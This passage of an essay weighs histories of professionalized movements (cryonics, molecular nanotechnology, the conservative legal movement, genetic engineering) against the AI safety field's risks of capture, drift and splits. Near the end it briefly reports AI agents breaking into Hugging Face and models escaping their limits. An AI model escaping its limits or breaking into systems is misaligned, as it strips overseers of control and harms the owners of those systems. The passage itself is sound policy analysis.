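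Some researchers borrow concepts from history, such as deterrence, while others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. He therefore rejects plans to leave AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, because rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for that work. History can also make bold proposals respectable. A plan to give an international body control of AI chips sounds less absurd because governments once seriously discussed doing the same with dangerous nuclear materials.

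Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. He chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how they had been governed. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against "ahistorical juxtapositions" and denies that history provides blueprints. It notes that states fought the spread of nuclear weapons with the measures they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. RAND and the Long Run Institute spent two years on a project about applying history to AI governance, according to SIERC's *New Report* (2025).

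Hatz's defence also applies to movements, if people use the histories to decide what to watch for. It does not support the claim that AI safety will probably lose its critics or its purpose.

### The movements that nobody studies

All six movements grew large enough to attract historians, and each shows some part of professionalization unusually clearly. They help explain how a mechanism works, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it operates. The selection would have missed, for example, a small society that hired a secretary, kept its aims and attracted little interest.

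Muehlhauser faced a similar problem in his 2017 study of young fields for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to help AI risk research grow. He looked for fields that had helpful sources and resembled AI risk research as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016. Choosing fields with helpful sources favours movements that succeeded or whose members liked writing about themselves. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories but investigated only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warned that his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be wrong than his impressions of bioethics. He also asked how fields grow rather than whether they keep their aims.

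His study does include two fields that hardly grew. One is cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures when doctors can no longer help them, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and only about 250 people had been preserved when Muehlhauser wrote. The other is molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would position atoms precisely enough to build almost anything. Its supporters have promoted it since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest.

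Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology appealed to the public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of scientists in the nearest established fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Those scientists resented the attention that unproven ideas were getting, and some wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money. One cryonicist's history claims that cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed a society's bylaws to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

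Muehlhauser is very unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. That explanation deserves a lot of weight, because even polite advocates would have struggled to raise money for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

Staying outside the scientific establishment did not make either field large, and it is unclear whether this protected their missions. Cryonicists and Drexler's supporters both kept their original aims, but cryonicists have not revived anyone, and Drexler's supporters lost the word "nanotechnology" to chemists and materials scientists, who mostly use it for other work. Neither group faced much temptation to compromise, because few people offered them money or access. Their loyalty to the original idea is therefore weak evidence of how they would have behaved with a government contract.

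AI safety also faces hostility from related fields. Campos and Schiff describe its dispute with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Some people in AI ethics call fears of extinction pseudoscientific. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, critics asked why he had not done the same two years earlier, when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru over a paper on the problems of large language models. AI safety grew anyway, because it had wealthy donors and AI companies were hiring.

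Another of Muehlhauser's cases suggests that the six histories may be too gloomy. The first public-interest law firms of the American conservative legal movement relied on local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz told donors that dependence on business was undermining the movement. Several foundations moved their money, and a second generation of firms brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some. The movement came closer to its stated principles as it became thoroughly professional. Members of its Federalist Society also kept debating and gave up several of their own legal theories. The movement's aims seldom threatened its main donors' fortunes, an advantage that AI safety may lack. Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, warns other movements against making "carbon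 copies" of the conservative movement's organizations.

### What else could have caused the changes

Movements change for many reasons besides salaries. Their members age, tire and die, as many did in ACT UP. A movement may win and need a new goal. Politics can turn against it, as happened before the climate bill failed in 2010. The danger can also seem less urgent over time, as fallout did once the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground.

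These explanations predict different things. If age is responsible, volunteer groups should change as much as staffed groups of the same age. If success is responsible, the change should follow a victory rather than the hiring of staff. A shift in politics should affect groups with and without staff at about the same time, and a loss of urgency should show up in attendance and donations before a group's aims change. The Montana river group was still young, and the fish it worked to protect was still endangered, when it turned its attention to weeds, which leaves the salaries as the most likely cause. But that is one small group, and the account comes from a disappointed member.

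Two episodes in genetic engineering show how hard the causes are to separate. In the 1970s scientists largely observed a voluntary pause on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California helped them agree on safety rules. When some scientists called for a pause on clinical germline editing in 2019, other leading scientists opposed it. Vermeer notes that by then more people had a stake, commercial interests had grown, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety. Someone who distrusts professionals could attribute the opposition to commercial interests, but the other two changes could also explain it.

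A better test would start with many similar groups working on the same cause in the same years. A foundation would choose by lottery which groups got money for staff, and researchers would follow all of them for perhaps ten years, including those that closed. They would record what each group spent money on, what it refused to do and who left. If no foundation would agree to a lottery, researchers could compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. AI safety funders probably have the records to try that comparison.

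Even this test would have gaps. There are few AI safety organizations, and those that didn't get a grant might lose their best people to those that did. The test also wouldn't detect changes that affect the whole field, such as donors shifting the balance towards moderates. Kim's follow-up of environmental groups in North Carolina is closer to this design than any of the six histories, but it measured survival, not whether groups kept their aims.

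Six cases are better evidence than one, but they are not independent, because most of them unfolded largely in the United States after 1945, under the same tax laws and with some of the same foundations. So the second premise is plausible for particular episodes, such as the Montana group or Geer's dismissal, but unproven for whole movements.

### Where AI safety differs

Some of the people who warn about AI also build it or own part of a company that does. The atomic scientists had built the bomb, but they had no financial stake in it. Campos and Schiff suspect that these ties make funders reluctant to support work that would seem too hostile to AI companies. They also describe a long argument over $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up a dangerous race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given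 Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

Ownership makes capture more likely. The experience of bioethicists and security consultants gives good reason to be confident of that, though not of how large the effect is. Ownership also makes splits more likely, because colleagues already disagree about whether the laboratories are allies. But ties to the laboratories have also been useful. In 2023 the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and oil executives never did anything comparable for the early environmentalists.

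The dominance of a few donors is less unusual. American geriatrics, the medicine of old age, owes much of its growth to the John A. Hartford Foundation, which had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Muehlhauser regards that effort as broadly successful, so a field can succeed with a dominant donor. But Hartford's money did not depend on the silence of the doctors it supported. In AI safety, having a few dominant donors makes capture somewhat more likely, especially if their wealth is in AI companies. It probably makes open splits less likely, since groups that depend on the same foundation have reason to stay polite. It could either reduce or increase drift, because a small group of donors can correct a mistake as quickly as the conservative foundations did, or spread one just as quickly.

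These histories offer the least guidance on how AI safety's faster pace will affect it. Psychoanalysts took decades to build their training system, while OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators about two months after promising to admit them. Hatz observes that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. Rapid change should make slow drift less likely, because routines have little time to become fixed. It probably makes capture more likely, because companies can set the terms of access before anyone else has written rules, though both judgements are close to guesses.

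The central danger, a catastrophe caused by AI that people can no longer control, has not happened. Vermeer found scenarios of AI catastrophe less detailed and less rigorous than those for nuclear war, and there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. Environmentalists can measure carbon dioxide or count birds, but Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can learn from past extinctions of humanity. AI safety organizations therefore have to judge their work by substitute measures, such as papers published or tests completed, much as AIDS researchers once relied on T-cell counts. Relying on substitutes makes drift more likely, because an organization can improve its measure for years without reducing the danger. Splits are also more likely, because events seldom settle disagreements.

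These conclusions are fairly secure, but the difference is shrinking. When Vermeer wrote in 2024, AI agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. Researchers can now study real cases of models escaping their limits, though these are far from catastrophic.

AI safety also has no agreed technical core. Campos and Schiff report that some people call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning its researchers do not agree on which problems matter most. An approach may have only a few dozen people or fewer working on it, and a grantmaker may have to decide its future without an established way to judge it. This makes splits more likely, as it did among psychoanalysts, who also had no agreed way to measure results. Capture is probably more likely too, because a company that wants a reassuring opinion can look for a sincere expert who already holds it. But the lack of agreement also offers some protection.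 No faction in AI safety has the power that training analysts had, so none can easily stop the others from working.
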